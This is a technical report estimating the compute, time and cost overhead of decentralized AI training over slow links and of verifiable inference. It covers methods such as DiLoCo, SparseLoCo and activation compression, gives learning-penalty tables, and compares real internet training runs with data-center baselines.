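# The overhead cost of verifiable and decentralized AI training and inference

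## What is being priced, and against what

Companies normally train and run large AI models in data centers that a single firm controls. Decentralized AI spreads the same work over machines in different places, often with different owners. Verifiable AI produces evidence that lets an outsider check whether a machine carried out the computation its operator declared. Both require extra computing, time or money, and this overhead ranges from a few percent to a factor of a thousand or more, depending on the method.

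This report measures overhead against a plain run, which is the same training or inference (using a finished model to get answers) done in one trusted data center with no proof attached. The overhead multiple is the total compute used divided by the compute a plain run needs for a result of equal quality, so a multiple of 2 means twice the compute. Quality must be equal because a method could otherwise lower its multiple by delivering a worse model.

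### Training in one data center

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, used to predict what comes next in a text. The text enters the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training repeats one step many times. The machines run a batch of text, often millions of tokens, forward through the model and measure how wrong the predictions are. Then they work backward to find which small change to each weight would reduce the error. This list of changes is called the gradient, and the machines use it to adjust the weights.

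One chip would take far too long, so engineers make copies. Each replica (a full copy of the model) takes a share of the batch and computes its own gradient. All replicas then average their gradients before any weight changes, so that every copy starts the next step identical. This is data parallelism, and the online textbook How To Scale Your Model, in *How to Parallelize a Transformer for Training*, derives when it works well. Computing time grows with the number of tokens each chip handles per step. The time to exchange gradients depends only on the size of the model. Communication therefore stays hidden behind computation as long as

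tokens per chip per step > C / W

where C is the chip's speed in FLOP per second (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation on real numbers) and W is the bandwidth of its links in bytes per second. For Google's TPU v5p chip, using its links along one direction of the network, the threshold comes to about 2,550 tokens. With a link a thousand times slower, each chip would need a thousand times more tokens per step to stay busy. Batches cannot grow like that forever, because past a certain size the gradient is already almost free of noise and extra text teaches the model little.

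Large models also do not fit on one chip. Training with a common optimizer takes about 10 bytes of memory per parameter, so a 96 GB chip can train a model of at most about 9 billion parameters. Each replica of a larger model is spread across many chips, which exchange partial results during the computation. Reflection AI, for example, pretrained its Beam model on 6,144 Nvidia GB300 GPUs (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). Each GPU has 1.8 terabytes per second of bandwidth to the others in its 72-GPU rack and 400 gigabits per second, a small fraction of that, to GPUs in other racks. When the engineers split a replica's layer across GPUs, they kept all the pieces in one rack.

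The plain run also loses time to slow machines and interruptions. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), an operations report on a 504-GPU cluster, explains that the machines synchronize at every step, so one slow node stalls the whole job. It cites a study of production clusters in which slow machines and uneven workloads wasted 10.4% of all GPU-hours, and Meta's count of 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3 405B. The baseline includes such losses because comparing a decentralized run with the theoretical peak of its chips would count waste that every data center has as overhead of decentralization.

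### Two rules for counting the work

Two approximations do most of the arithmetic in this field. Both appear in the work of Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*:

- a forward pass takes about 2 × parameters FLOP per token;
- training takes about 6 × parameters × tokens FLOP.

The 2 comes from one multiplication and one addition per parameter in the forward pass. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) explains that the backward pass takes about twice as much computation because it computes two sets of derivatives, one for the weights and one for the intermediate values. That adds about 4 operations per parameter, for a total of about 6.

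Many current models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only part of the network, so the FLOP count uses only active parameters. Beam has 501.3 billion parameters, of which 23.4 billion are active for any one token, and Reflection AI pretrained it on 23.8 trillion tokens. The rule gives 6 × 23.4 billion × 23.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The run took 21.9 days on 6,144 GPUs, or about 3.2 million GPU-hours. Upstage's *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes a smaller plain run with 12 billion active parameters and about 20 trillion tokens, or roughly 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Upstage had 480 GPUs and aimed to finish in three months.

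For inference, Beam needs about 47 billion FLOP per token. A 1,000-token question with a 500-token answer comes to 7 × 10¹³ FLOP, a tiny fraction of the compute used for training. The machine must still hold all 501.3 billion parameters in memory, whichever ones it uses.

The rules leave out the computation for attention, the mechanism by which each token draws on the tokens before it. This computation grows with the length of the text. Under the fuller formula of Kaplan and colleagues, Solar Open's attention requires as much computation as its parameters at a context of around 30,000 tokens, and the model accepts up to 131,072. The 2 × parameters rule therefore works for short texts but can substantially underestimate the computation for long ones.

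### Degrees of decentralization

The mildest form of decentralization is one owner with several sites. In *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, Microsoft describes a network of its own data centers that supports a single training job. Owners usually split training across sites because it is hard to find several gigawatts of electricity in one place. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* concluded that, with a dedicated fiber network, one run could span dozens of sites thousands of kilometers apart without significantly increasing training time or construction costs.

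Approved partners are further along. They are separate organizations that know each other and have agreed to cooperate, such as a group of hospitals training a diagnostic model together. They may have ordinary network connections and different hardware. They can also rely on reputations, contracts and lawyers for some of the assurance that cryptography would otherwise have to provide.

At the far end, the participants are strangers in a permissionless network, which anyone can join without approval, and one person may join under many names. Some participants may be Byzantine, meaning that they can behave arbitrarily, through a fault or on purpose. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) describes the goal as thousands of small data centers or individual consumers pooling their spare compute. The network links are much slower here. *Beyond A Single AI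 Cluster* (Dong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) puts community networks below 10 gigabits per second, and Epoch AI takes 60 megabits per second as a typical home upload speed.

The terminology is not settled. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, use "distributed" for training across many sites under one coordinator and "decentralised" for community computing without one. They add that no training protocol had yet become fully decentralized. Their distinction suits policy, where it matters whether anyone can shut down a run. For cost estimates, it helps to separate distance from distrust, because each adds its own overhead and can occur without the other. A company with sites in two states has long links but can trust its own machines, while two rivals renting machines in the same building have reason to check each other's work even though their links are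 short.

### What a verifier has to trust

Verification is a separate change to the plain run, and it can be useful even when all the machines are in one room. A customer who pays for a large model sees only the answers. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) point out in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* that the provider could be serving a smaller or more coarsely rounded model than the one it advertises. The available checks differ mostly in what the customer still has to trust.

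Statistical checks add the least overhead. One example is an activation fingerprint, a compact record of a model's internal values that a verifier can compare with what the advertised model should produce. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a related protocol. The provider first publishes a commitment to the weights, a short value that would expose any later change to them. For each answer, it also commits to all the internal values. The verifier then picks a random path back through the network and inspects the values and weights along it. This takes the provider milliseconds. It catches a provider who substitutes another model, but researchers have not yet secured it against one who fabricates the internal values. The verifier must therefore assume that any cheating is of the expected kind, and must also accept some chance of error.

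Hardware attestation uses a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-protected area that can attest, with a cryptographic signature, which program it ran. The verifier has to trust that the manufacturer built the chip as promised and kept no copy of the signing key. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) adds that a bug in the chip's internal code, or an attack that reads secrets from its physical behavior, would break the guarantee of correctness and the secrecy of the data. The overheads it cites, 1.05 to 2.13 times, come from image classifiers of the 2010s, so they are weak evidence of the overhead for language models.

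Another option is to have someone else rerun the computation. If two parties report different results, a referee can settle the dispute without repeating all the work, because each party has committed to the state of the computation after every step. The referee checks whether the parties already disagree at the midpoint, then keeps halving the disputed stretch until a single step remains, and reruns only that step. A computation of a billion steps takes about thirty such checks. The verifier has to trust that at least one honest party had the inputs, repeated the work and objected in time. Two honest machines can also disagree in the last digits, because GPU arithmetic rounds its results and the rounding depends on the order of the additions. Some systems force every machine to use the same order. *TAO* (2025) instead accepts results that agree within set tolerances.

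Cryptographic proofs require the least trust. A zero-knowledge proof is a short proof that a stated computation was done correctly, and it hides the computation's private inputs. Anyone can check it in milliseconds to seconds without trusting a chip maker or relying on an honest observer. The checker must still trust the mathematics and look carefully at what the proof states. Proof systems usually work on a version of the model rounded to whole numbers, so the proof covers that version, whose answers can differ slightly from the original's. None of these methods shows that the declared computation was a sensible one to run, and a proof of training can be valid even if the training data was poisoned.

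### Units of cost

Machine time is the fair basis for comparison, so "compute spent" means capacity reserved, whether the machine was training, proving or waiting. Extra FLOP are a natural unit for a learning algorithm that needs more steps, but they leave out the time a GPU sits idle waiting for the network, which its owner still pays for. They also don't fit cryptography. Xia and colleagues note that provers (the parties that produce proofs) compute with whole numbers, up to about 256 bits wide, and until very recently did not use the parts of a GPU that make AI fast.

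The cost of a run is only loosely related to the machine time it uses. Dong and colleagues observe that interruptible cloud machines are cheaper but have volatile prices, and that interruptions force some work to start over. A run that takes twice the GPU-hours at a third of the hourly price still costs a third less overall.

Wall-clock time has to be measured separately from cost, because adding machines can shorten it without lowering the bill. For a chatbot, the delay per answer may matter more than anything else. A dispute procedure can add almost no computing when nobody objects, but the answer stays provisional until the period for objections ends. That wait is too long for a conversation, though acceptable for a payment that settles the next day.

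Proving requires a minimum amount of memory, and extra time cannot make up for a shortage. Xia and colleagues found that they could not prove one fine-tuning configuration of a 13-billion-parameter model on a 40 GB GPU but could on an 80 GB one.

### The accounting formula

One formula can combine most of these costs:

overhead multiple = (L / u) × (R + v)

L is the learning penalty, the factor by which training compute must grow to make up for infrequent or compressed synchronization. L is 1 if the method doesn't harm learning. The compute utilization, u, is the share of time the hardware spends training instead of waiting for the network, relative to the plain run. R is the number of units of work paid for per unit used. It is 2 if two strangers do every task and the network keeps one result, and 1.25 if the network discards one contribution in five. The last term, v, is the cost of checking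 as a fraction of the cost of one plain run.

Under the training rule, a hypothetical model with 3 billion parameters needs 1.08 × 10²¹ FLOP to train on 60 billion tokens of text. On GPUs that sustain 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, the plain run takes 1,000 GPU-hours, or 100 hours on ten GPUs. At $2 per GPU-hour, it costs $2,000.

Now let strangers train it over the internet, with L = 1.2, u = 0.8, R = 1.25 and v = 0.15. Then

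(1.2 / 0.8) × (1.25 + 0.15) = 1.5 × 1.4 = 2.1

and the run needs 2,100 GPU-hours. Of these, 1,875 go to training and 225 to checking. With twenty GPUs on the training and others checking alongside, it finishes in about 94 hours, slightly sooner than the plain run on ten. If the owners accept $0.80 an hour for hardware that would otherwise stand idle, the bill is $1,680, less than the data center charged. The multiple is 2.1 in every case.

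If the strangers must also supply a cryptographic proof of every step, v rises to 1,000, roughly the ratio that Xia and colleagues report for proving a fine-tuning step. The multiple then jumps to about 1,500, and whether R is 1.25 or 2 no longer makes a visible difference. The formula somewhat overstates the multiple here, because dividing the checking by u assumes that provers wait on the network as much as trainers do. If provers could work without waiting, the multiple would be about 1,200, which is still prohibitive.

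The same formula applies to inference, with L = 1 because nothing is being learned. The plain run is then the same model answering the same question in one data center. The formula doesn't measure how long the user waits or whether the job fits in memory, so those need separate figures.

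## Training over slow links: communication time and lost learning

Slow links raise L / u in the accounting formula in two ways. Time spent waiting for the network lowers u, the compute utilization. Methods that shorten the wait raise L, the learning penalty, because the model learns a little less from each batch.

With ordinary data parallelism over home connections, the waiting alone settles the matter. Epoch AI did the sum for DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters. Its developers trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens in batches of about 63 million, which makes roughly 235,000 updates. At each update, every replica has to send one 32-bit number per parameter and receive one back. At 60 megabits per second (Mbps) this takes

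2 × 671 billion × 32 bits / 60 Mbps ≈ 8 days

so the exchanges would take about 5,000 years, before counting any computation. If each exchange had to finish within ten minutes, the largest possible model would have about 600 million parameters.

Engineers can raise u by exchanging updates less often, by making them smaller, or by sending them while the machines go on computing.

### Synchronizing less often

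Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind published DiLoCo in 2023, and most later methods are variations on it. One round goes like this:

1. Every replica starts from the same weights.
2. Each replica trains alone for a number of inner steps on its own share of the data. It uses an ordinary optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes), usually one called AdamW.
3. Each replica subtracts its new weights from the starting weights. The difference is its pseudo-gradient.
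4. The replicas average their pseudo-gradients, and an outer optimizer applies the average to the starting weights. The outer optimizer has momentum, which means that it also carries over a fading share of earlier updates.

With 500 inner steps, the replicas communicate 500 times less often, which reduces the 5,000 years to 10. That is still impractical. Epoch AI reports that DiLoCo's developers saw only a small drop in performance at that setting.

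*Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) uses simulations to estimate the bandwidth needed between data centers to train a 405-billion-parameter model. For the hardware to spend half its time computing, data parallelism needs about 127 gigabits per second (Gbps), while DiLoCo needs 2 Gbps with 100 inner steps and 0.7 Gbps with 300. For 95% utilization, the requirements rise to 324, 34 and 13 Gbps, respectively. A company can get such links between its sites, but a home upload speed of 0.06 Gbps is below even the lowest of these requirements.

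Streaming DiLoCo (Douillard et al., 2025) divides the parameters into groups, and replicas synchronize one group at a time while they continue training. This lowers peak traffic without changing the total. *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (Sarfi, Thérien et al., 2026) reports that dividing a 1-billion-parameter model into three groups cut the peak from 35 to 12 megabytes and left the final loss (the prediction error on held-out text) unchanged.

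If the transfers overlap completely with the computing, u is close to 1 for as long as a round's communication takes no longer than its computing. Epoch AI estimated how much room this leaves, starting from a round with 38 minutes of computing and 7 of communication, as in Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1 run. It looks as if the same links could serve a model five times larger. But developers train larger models on larger clusters, which finish their inner steps sooner. For a model n times larger, Epoch AI assumes n² times the computing power and a batch n^0.3 times larger. Computing time per round then changes by n × n^0.3 / n² = n^−0.7, while communication time grows with n. The two are equal when

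38 / n^0.7 = 7n

which gives n ≈ 2.7. So overlap helps, but a growing cluster eats up much of the gain.

### Sending less each time

Quantization means rounding each number to fewer bits. Going from 32 bits to 8 cuts traffic fourfold, and going to 4 cuts it eightfold. Sarfi and colleagues went down to 2 bits by sorting the values into four equal-width bins and sending each value's bin number, plus a small table of the bins' average values. On a 512-million-parameter model trained with their own method, 2 bits and 32 bits both gave a loss of 2.70. With 1 bit, the loss was 4.79 and the model was useless.

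Sparsification goes further by leaving most values out. In the top-k version, a replica sends only the k largest entries of its update. Simply throwing away the rest would lose information in every round, so the replica keeps what it didn't send and adds it to the next update, a technique called error feedback. Sarfi and colleagues combined all of this with DiLoCo's inner steps in a method called SparseLoCo. Let Δ be a replica's pseudo-gradient, e its store of unsent changes, m the message it sends and θ the shared weights. After each set of inner steps:

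- e ← βe + Δ. The replica adds the new pseudo-gradient to its store, after shrinking the old contents slightly (β is usually 0.95).
- m = Q(Top-k(e)). It picks the k largest entries and rounds them, here with the 2-bit quantizer Q.
- e ← e − m. It removes what it is about to send.
- θ ← θ − α × (average of m over all replicas). Every replica applies the same averaged update, with step size α.

Suppose one weight's pseudo-gradient is 0.1 in every round, too small to send. The store for that weight holds 0.1 after the first round, 0.195 after the second and 0.285 after the third, and eventually the value is large enough to send.

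SparseLoCo has no outer momentum, although DiLoCo needs it. In the same tests, removing momentum raised DiLoCo's loss from 2.76 to 2.87. But adding top-k to DiLoCo with momentum worked badly, and Sarfi and colleagues suspect that momentum kept repeating the few large entries that were sent. The store of unsent changes carries old updates forward much as momentum does, so it can replace momentum. With 8 replicas and 15 inner steps, SparseLoCo reached a loss of 2.70 while sending about 3% of the values, compared with 2.76 for dense DiLoCo and 2.69 for the plain run. Compression added only 0.03% to the computation.

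In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) used SparseLoCo to train a 72-billion-parameter model over the internet and report a compression of more than 146-fold. The method divides each weight matrix into blocks of 64 × 64 = 4,096 values and keeps the 64 largest in each. Each kept value takes 2 bits, plus 12 bits for its position in the block, since 2¹² = 4,096.

- Every value at 32 bits: 4,096 × 32 = 131,072 bits
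- SparseLoCo: 64 × (2 + 12) = 896 bits
- Ratio: 131,072 / 896 ≈ 146

Positions take up six-sevenths of the message. A perfect code would need about 7.4 bits per position and would raise the compression ratio to about 219. Lidin and colleagues found that codes near this limit added significant overhead, although Sarfi and colleagues describe one that comes within about 0.6 bits of it with negligible overhead. The choice of baseline affects the ratio more. Many plain runs exchange 16-bit gradients, and compared with those the compression is 73-fold.

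In Epoch AI's example, combining 30 inner steps with 146-fold compression cuts traffic by a factor of 4,380, which reduces communication time from 5,000 years to a little over one. The same compression with DiLoCo's 500 inner steps would cut the time to under a month, but experiments suggest the model would learn less well. When Sarfi and colleagues sent 64 of every 4,096 values from 8 replicas, the loss was 2.74 with 15 inner steps, 2.89 with 50 and 3.02 with 100. The best share of values to send rose from about 3% at 15 inner steps to 25% at 100. Longer rounds produce updates that contain more information, and a very sparse message drops too much of it.

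Downloads are a second limit. A compressed update for a 72-billion-parameter model is about 2 gigabytes. Replicas pick different positions to send, and in Covenant-72B each replica downloaded the selected messages separately. With 20 replicas, each would download about 37 gigabytes per round, which takes ten minutes at 500 megabits per second. Lidin and colleagues report an average of only 70 seconds of communication per round, with downloads capped at 500 megabits per second and uploads at 110. These figures are inconsistent, since one upload alone would take more than two minutes. They would roughly agree if the caps were in megabytes per second. With 10,000 replicas, each participant would have to download about 20 terabytes per round, so some server would need to add up the messages first.

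### Splitting the model by layers

In the methods described so far, every participant holds a full replica of the model. By the earlier rule of about 10 bytes of memory per parameter, a replica of a 671-billion-parameter model needs about 6.7 terabytes, far more than any home computer has. *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (2024) concludes that participants without large clusters have to split the model among themselves. Fully sharded training, the usual data-center method, splits every layer across many machines, which must all exchange data at each layer over links that approach a terabyte per second.

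Splitting the model between layers puts less load on the network. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Koneputugodage et al., 2026) describes how Pluralis Research, a company that develops decentralized training, does this. Pluralis divides the model into stages of consecutive layers and gives each machine one stage. The first stage processes the text and passes its activations (intermediate values) to the second, and so on to the end. In the backward pass, gradients travel the same route in reverse. Each machine exchanges data only with the stages before and after its own. Several machines hold copies of each stage, so the network doesn't lose part of the model when one of them leaves.

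This works better for bigger models. If a layer has width d, each token needs d numbers to cross from one stage to the next. The layer's weight matrices have on the order of d² entries, so the computation per token grows with d². Doubling the width therefore doubles the traffic and quadruples the computation, so each machine does twice as much computation per bit it receives. Epoch AI credits this observation to the 2023 SWARM project, whose developers called it the square-cube law.

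At home internet speeds, the law alone is not enough. Take a layer of width 8,192 with 0.9 billion parameters, about the size of those in Covenant-72B. For each token, a machine in the middle of the chain uploads 8,192 activations to the next stage and 8,192 gradients to the previous one. At 16 bits each, this takes 4.4 milliseconds at 60 Mbps. A GPU that sustains 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second needs only 18 microseconds for the layer's computation (6 × 0.9 billion FLOP), so it would be idle more than 99% of the time. DiLoCo doesn't reduce this traffic. Its inner steps make exchanges between replicas less frequent, but the activations and gradients for every token still have to pass between stages.

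The remaining option is to compress the activations, which is harder than compressing updates. *Learned Subspace Compression for Communication-Efficient Pipeline Parallelism* (2026) explains that replicas compute their updates independently, so the compression errors can partly cancel when the updates are averaged, whereas an error in an activation enters the next layer's computation and carries through all the layers after it.

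*Subspace Networks* (Pluralis, 2025) compresses the activations sent between stages by restricting them during training. All the activations of width d must lie in one fixed subspace with a much smaller dimension r. A stage can then send r coordinates instead of d numbers, and the next stage can reconstruct the activations in full. Pluralis reports up to 100 times less communication, and says that billion-parameter models trained over 80 Mbps links learned as well as models split over 100 Gbps links.

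In the example above, 100-fold compression cuts the upload time to 44 microseconds per token. A stage of three such layers takes 54 microseconds to compute and needs about 27 gigabytes of memory. If the transfers overlap with the computing, the GPU could stay busy, at least when the network's delays are small. The method limits the developer's design choices because it confines some of the weights to the shared subspace and needs a modified optimizer to keep them there. *Learned Subspace Compression* calls this intrusive and proposes a learned compression instead. These results don't show whether such a narrow subspace would be enough for models with far more than a billion parameters.

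### Turning a higher loss into compute

Researchers usually report lost learning as a higher loss, but the accounting formula measures it in compute. The study by Charles and colleagues provides the data to convert loss into compute. They trained models of seven sizes, from 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters, both with data parallelism and with DiLoCo on 1, 2, 4 and 8 replicas, using 30 inner steps per round for DiLoCo. They trained each model on 20 tokens per parameter, regardless of the number of replicas, and searched for the best learning rate and batch size in every case.

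In the data-parallel runs, the loss fell in proportion to P^−0.0953, where P is the number of parameters. Training compute was 6 × P × 20P, so it grew with the square of P, and the loss fell as compute to the power −0.0477. Turning this around gives

L ≈ (loss of the distributed run / loss of the plain run)^21

By this rule, offsetting a 1% higher loss takes about 23% more compute. The table below gives the change in loss relative to data parallelism, with a rough estimate of L for 8 replicas.

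| Parameters | Plain-run loss | 2 replicas | 4 replicas | 8 replicas | L at 8 replicas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | 3.485 | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% | 2.2 |
| 180 million | 2.950 | +0.3% | +1.1% | +2.3% | 1.6 |
| 550 million | 2.653 | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% | 1.4 |
| 2.4 billion | 2.326 | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% | 1.25 |
| 10 billion | 2.090 | −0.2% | +0.3% | not run | – |

Adding replicas increases the loss, but less so for larger models. DiLoCo with a single replica, which saves no communication, reached a loss 0.1 to 0.4% lower than data parallelism at all seven model sizes, apparently because the outer momentum itself helps. DiLoCo also tolerates larger batches. Larger batches mean fewer steps for the same amount of text, so a run with more machines can finish sooner even on a fast network.

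Charles and colleagues conclude that DiLoCo scales better than data parallelism. Their larger runs support this for two replicas, but the evidence for four is weaker. The curves they fitted to models of up to 2.4 billion parameters imply that DiLoCo with four replicas should outperform data parallelism above about 4 billion. But at 4 and 10 billion parameters it was still about 0.3% worse than data parallelism, the same gap as at 2.4 billion. The team set the learning rates of these two larger models by formula instead of by search, which may account for some of the difference, but it would still be unsafe to assume that the gap will disappear as models grow.

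### From 8 replicas to 10,000

Epoch AI reads the same study as showing that going from 1 replica to 8 is like losing a factor of 1.5 in training compute. If the penalty grows as a power of the number of replicas N, then

8^a = 1.5, so a = ln 1.5 / ln 8 ≈ 0.195 and L ≈ N^0.195

which gives 1.8 for 20 replicas and 6 for 10,000. Epoch AI calls this extrapolation naive, and small changes in the input move it a lot. Charles and colleagues also fitted one formula to all their DiLoCo runs, in which the loss is proportional to P^−0.0985 × N^0.0116. The resulting exponent is 0.0116 / (0.0985 / 2) ≈ 0.236. The penalty is then 1.6 for 8 replicas, 2.0 for 20 and almost 9 for 10,000.

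These figures may be too high, because they average over small models, which are affected most. They also compare 8 replicas with single-replica DiLoCo, which performs slightly better than the plain run. Compared with the plain run at 2.4 billion parameters, L was only 1.25. Extrapolating from that value gives an L of 2.7 for 10,000 replicas.

Newer experiments with more replicas suggest that they are too low. In *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?*, Horoi, Thérien and colleagues (2026) trained a 178-million-parameter model on 1 to 128 replicas. The loss rose by 0.5% from 1 replica to 2, by 1.9% from 8 to 16, and by 5% from 64 to 128, whereas a power law in the number of replicas, N, would give the same percentage increase for every doubling. They also trained a 512-million-parameter model on 64 replicas and got a loss of 2.863, while a plain run of the 178-million-parameter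 model reached 2.881 with about an eighth of the compute. The learning penalty was therefore around 7, compared with the 2.2 given by the N^0.195 rule.

SparseLoCo has the same problem. Even at the best level of compression, the losses that Sarfi and colleagues report for a 512-million-parameter model with 32 replicas correspond to an L of about 1.9 at 15 inner steps and about 4 at 50.

Drift between replicas causes the smaller part of the lost learning. Replicas that train alone move apart, and the average of several good models may not be a good model. In *How Inner Optimizers Shape Replica Scaling*, Belilovsky, Horoi and colleagues (2026) ran 64 replicas of a 178-million-parameter model and averaged them after every step, which left no time for drift. The loss still rose from 2.880 to 3.157. With 30 inner steps between averages, it was 3.208.

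Most of the damage comes from dividing the batch. The total batch stays fixed in these experiments, so each of 64 replicas gets 1/64 of it and computes a noisier gradient. If the optimizer only scaled gradients, averaging would remove the extra noise. But AdamW also divides each entry by its recent typical size, and doing this to 64 noisy gradients before averaging gives a different result from doing it once to their average. *High dimensional theory of two-phase optimizers* (2026) similarly shows mathematically that, with a simpler optimizer in a DiLoCo-like scheme, several workers produce more noise than one worker with the same total batch.

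This probably also explains why large models suffer less, since they train best with larger batches, which make each replica's share less noisy. It also shows how extreme 10,000 replicas would be. The 512-million-parameter models used batches of about 2 million tokens, which would give each of 10,000 replicas only 200 tokens per step. Even the 63-million-token batch in Epoch AI's DeepSeek example would give each replica only 6,300. However, 10,000 machines can form fewer replicas. If the model's layers are split into 100 stages, with one machine per stage, the machines form 100 replicas, and L depends on the number of replicas.

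### Better optimizers

If the problem is how the optimizer treats noise, a different optimizer should help, and several do. MuLoCo, a 2025 method by Benjamin Thérien and colleagues, replaces AdamW with a newer optimizer called Muon. An update to a weight matrix usually has a few strong directions and many weak ones, and Muon makes them about equally strong. IsoLoCo, a method by Horoi and colleagues, does something similar in the outer step, which happens only once per round, so it takes much less computation. At 128 replicas, IsoLoCo's loss was 9.7% above the plain run's, compared with 16.5% for DiLoCo.

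Belilovsky and colleagues got better results with two other optimizers, SOAP and SPlus. Both first rotate the update into coordinates in which the noise in different entries is nearly independent. SOAP then rescales each entry as AdamW would, while SPlus keeps only the entry's sign. This spreads the noise evenly over all directions. With AdamW and 64 replicas, the loss curved hundreds of times more sharply than average in the noisiest direction, so small errors there did a lot of harm. With SPlus, the curvature in the noisiest direction was only 1.5 times the average.

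The next table gives their results for 512 million parameters, 96 replicas and 30 inner steps. The last column is a rough conversion based on how the loss of plain SOAP runs fell between 178 and 512 million parameters. It compares every method with the best plain run, which used SOAP, because a company training in its own data center would use the best optimizer.

| Inner optimizer | Plain-run loss | Loss at 96 replicas | Rise | L against the best plain run |
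|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 2.646 | 2.958 | 12% | more than 8 |
| Muon | 2.586 | 2.787 | 8% | 6.6 |
| SOAP | 2.563 | 2.676 | 4% | 2.6 |
| SPlus | 2.610 | 2.663 | 2% | 2.4 |

For 96 replicas, the N^0.195 rule gives 2.4. Epoch AI's extrapolation, which started from AdamW runs with at most 8 replicas, is therefore far too optimistic for AdamW at this size but about right for the best optimizer so far. That match is partly luck, but it makes the rule a usable guess for up to about a hundred replicas. The guess is cautious for models much larger than half a billion parameters if the penalty keeps shrinking with model size. SOAP and SPlus need more memory than Muon, which matters much more to a volunteer with one chip than to a data center with many.

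### Choosing the length of a round

Longer rounds raise u and L together, so the number of inner steps has a best value. Horoi and colleagues measured DiLoCo's loss at four settings, with 8 replicas of the 178-million-parameter model. Suppose that one exchange takes as long as 30 inner steps. With L set to 1 at 30 inner steps, and the same conversion from loss to compute as before:

| Inner steps | Loss | Relative L | u | L / u |
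|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2.950 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 2.0 |
| 60 | 2.957 | 1.05 | 0.67 | 1.6 |
| 120 | 2.976 | 1.20 | 0.80 | 1.5 |
| 240 | 3.008 | 1.51 | 0.89 | 1.7 |

The hardware is busier at 240 inner steps than at 120, but the run is more expensive. A faster link or a smaller message moves the optimum toward shorter rounds. If streaming could fit the whole exchange within the computing time, 30 inner steps would be the best of the four, with L / u close to 1. Larger models can use longer rounds, since Charles and colleagues found that their loss rises less as the inner steps increase.

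The calculation assumes that all the replicas are equally fast, but volunteers' machines vary in speed. If half the machines run at half speed and everyone waits for them, the fast ones are idle half the time. The network then uses two-thirds of its reserved capacity, and u can't exceed 0.67 however good the links are. Fixing the length of a round in minutes instead of steps avoids the wait, because fast machines can do more steps, but the replicas then contribute updates based on different amounts of text. Lidin and colleagues set a fixed window of 20 minutes and also expected every participant to provide at least eight Nvidia B200 GPUs, which kept the differences small. The controlled experiments behind this section's tables gave every replica an equal share of the batch, so their values of L apply to machines of equal speed.

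## What real runs across the internet have cost

The learning penalties in the previous section come from controlled experiments, mostly on models of a few billion parameters or fewer. Several groups have trained larger models over real internet connections. Their figures are a fairly direct test of the waiting time estimates, but a much weaker test of the learning penalty.

The table compares these runs with three plain runs. The FLOP counts use the 6 × parameters × tokens rule, except for Pluralis's 8B model, whose range comes from Epoch AI. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, so guessing scores about 25. Lidin and colleagues ran all the MMLU tests. Dashes mark missing figures.

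| Run | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP | Participants | Links | Utilization | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10B | 1T | 6 × 10²² | up to 14, approved | internet | 82% | 32.7 |
| Psyche Consilience | 40B | 1.2T | 2.9 × 10²³ | approved | internet | – | 24.2 |
| Pluralis Protocol Model | 8B | – | 0.6–6 × 10²³ | – | internet | – | – |
| Pluralis volunteer run | 7.5B | – | – | volunteers | internet | – | – |
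| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72B | 1.1T | 4.8 × 10²³ | up to 20 at a time, open | internet | 94.5% (disputable) | 67.1 |
| Google, Decoupled DiLoCo (2026) | 12B | – | – | one owner, four regions | 2–5 Gbps | – | – |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 7B | 2T | 8.4 × 10²² | one owner | data center | baseline | 41.7 |
| LLM360 K2 | 65B | 1.4T | 5.5 × 10²³ | one owner | data center | baseline | 65.5 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 70B | 2T | 8.4 × 10²³ | one owner | data center | baseline | 65.6 |

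### INTELLECT-1 and Consilience

Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 in 2024 on at most 14 nodes with eight Nvidia H100 GPUs each. It used DiLoCo with 100 inner steps and rounded the updates to 8 bits. A round took 38 minutes of computing and about 8.3 minutes of synchronizing, so utilization was 38 / 46.3, or 82%. (Epoch AI gives 7 minutes for the synchronizing, which would make it 84%.)

These times are plausible. An 8-bit update for 10 billion parameters is 10 gigabytes, and to average updates around a ring of 14 nodes, each node must send nearly twice that, or 18.6 gigabytes. Sending that much in 8.3 minutes takes about 300 Mbps. On a home connection with 60 Mbps of upload, the same exchange would take 41 minutes, and utilization would fall below 50%.

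The model's quality is harder to interpret. INTELLECT-1 scored below LLaMA-2-7B, which was trained with 40% more compute, on all seven tests that Lidin and colleagues ran. The gap was wide on MMLU but tiny on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions (44.8 against 45.1). Epoch AI estimates that INTELLECT-1's overall benchmark performance was close to that of Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a model from the same period with a similar compute budget. Neither comparison is precise enough to test the N^0.195 rule, which predicts a learning penalty of 1.7 for 14 replicas.

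Consilience did far worse for its size. Nous Research trained it on a network called Psyche with an optimizer called DeMo, which exchanges a heavily compressed update after every step instead of once per long round. The checkpoint that Lidin and colleagues tested had used more than three times the compute of LLaMA-2-7B by the FLOP rule, but it scored lower on all seven tests and did no better than guessing on MMLU.

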